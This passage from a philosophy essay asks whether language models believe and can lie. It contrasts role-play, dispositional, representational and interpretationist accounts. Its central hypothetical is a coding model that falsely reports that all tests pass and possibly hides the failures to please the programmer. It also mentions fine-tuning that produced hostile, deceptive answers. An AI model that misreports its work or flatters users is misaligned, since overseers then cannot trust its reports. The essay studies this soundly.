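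Shanahan developed the role-play account with colleagues in 2023. On this view, a network can produce the words of a physician or a Shakespearean villain, depending on the prompt, and the helpful assistant is another such character. If the assistant says "I believe the food is in the left box", this doesn't show that the network believes it, just as Macbeth's lines don't show what the actor believes. But an actor has her own beliefs, including beliefs about the play, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that comparisons with role-play typically presuppose such an underlying agent. A defender could answer that the network only has to produce what the character would say, but then nobody is playing the role in the ordinary sense.

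Experiments also suggest that some of the characters a network plays are stable. When researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model began giving hostile and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. The training seems to have strengthened a general "evil" trait that the network could already express. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that a stable character could be the believer, either within one conversation or across many. They also cite evidence that the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes true claims from false ones depends on the character being played. If so, examining that activity might not reveal a separate set of beliefs that belong to the network itself.

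### Lasting long enough to answer for a claim

To answer for a claim, a speaker must still exist when someone challenges it. If each believer existed for only one step of computation, it would take several to produce "the food is in the left box", and none would remain when the user asked how the speaker knew. A virtual instance or a thread lasts long enough to receive the question and give a reason or withdraw the claim.

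Suppose the user finds the box empty a week later. If she returns to the saved conversation, she can point this out and get the claim withdrawn. If she starts a new conversation, the same network may apologise, but only as a receptionist apologises for something a colleague said. The company can pay for any damage, but it never claimed that the food was there.

A character that recurs across conversations lasts longer than a single thread, so it is more natural to attribute general claims to it. If the assistant tells everyone that bats are birds, anyone can challenge the claim in any conversation. But the character can't withdraw it everywhere, because a correction in one conversation normally has no effect on the others. The character also has no view about the food except where a user has described the boxes. The thread is therefore the best candidate for holding the belief about the food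 on the reason-giving standard. The thread's short duration doesn't rule out belief, but it limits how long anyone can hold the speaker to the claim.

### Whether a model lied

Suppose a programmer asks a model with tools to repair a program and run 40 tests. According to the log, two tests failed, but the model reports, "All the tests pass." She complains that it lied. Liars usually say something they believe to be false and want the listener to believe it. So even if we grant that the model can assert things, she has to show that, when it wrote the report, it believed some tests had failed. She can't show this from the report alone, because an honest mistake would have produced the same sentence.

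On the scorekeeping account, the model wasn't entitled to its claim, because the log contradicted it. That makes the report a bad one, but to show that it was a lie, she also needs evidence that the model relied on the opposite claim, such as a line in its written reasoning like "two tests still fail, but she wants this finished today". An apology after she writes "you lied to me" would be much weaker evidence, because the model may only be agreeing with her, as models often do.

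A dispositionalist would ask what else the model did at the time. If it left the two faulty functions out of a demonstration, or went back to repair them after sending the report, it was acting as if the tests had failed. If it built new work on those functions without checking them, the report was probably a mistake. If it did some of both, it may not fit the stereotype of either belief well enough to support the accusation.

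For a representationalist, the best evidence would be inner activity that marked "two tests failed" as true while the model was writing the opposite. Researchers should then alter that activity and check whether the model stops avoiding the two functions. They would need a better probe than the one that failed on negated sentences, because it must distinguish "the tests pass" from "the tests do not pass". Even a good probe might show only what the character takes to be true. That would be enough if the character is the believer, but it wouldn't show that the network had a belief of its own.

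An interpretationist would compare explanations. The model may have believed that two tests had failed and wanted to please the programmer. It may instead have lost track of the log, or written "all the tests pass" because reports on finished repairs often contain those words. The interpretationist could give it many similar jobs, telling it in half of them that failures are fine and in the other half that she badly needs a clean result. If it hid failures mainly when she asked for a clean result, losing track of the log would not explain the difference. A desire to please would explain it better, though she would still have to check that her request hadn't just made the stock phrase more likely. Someone who prefers Chalmers's vocabulary could say, on the same evidence, that the model quasi-lied.

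Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that when a model says different things in different conversations, it might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and be lying in some of them. They also suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the different answers could all be sincere. We can't tell which explanation is right just from the variation in what the model says. To show that it was lying, we would need evidence that, within one conversation, its other behaviour kept depending on the failed tests while it denied them in its report.

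For a false report to be a lie, the belief and the report must also belong to the same speaker. Many systems divide a job between several runs of one network. Suppose one run reads the log and passes on a careless summary, "tests done", and another, which never sees the log, writes "all the tests pass". If each run is a separate believer, the programmer gets a false report but neither run has lied, because neither said anything it believed to be false.
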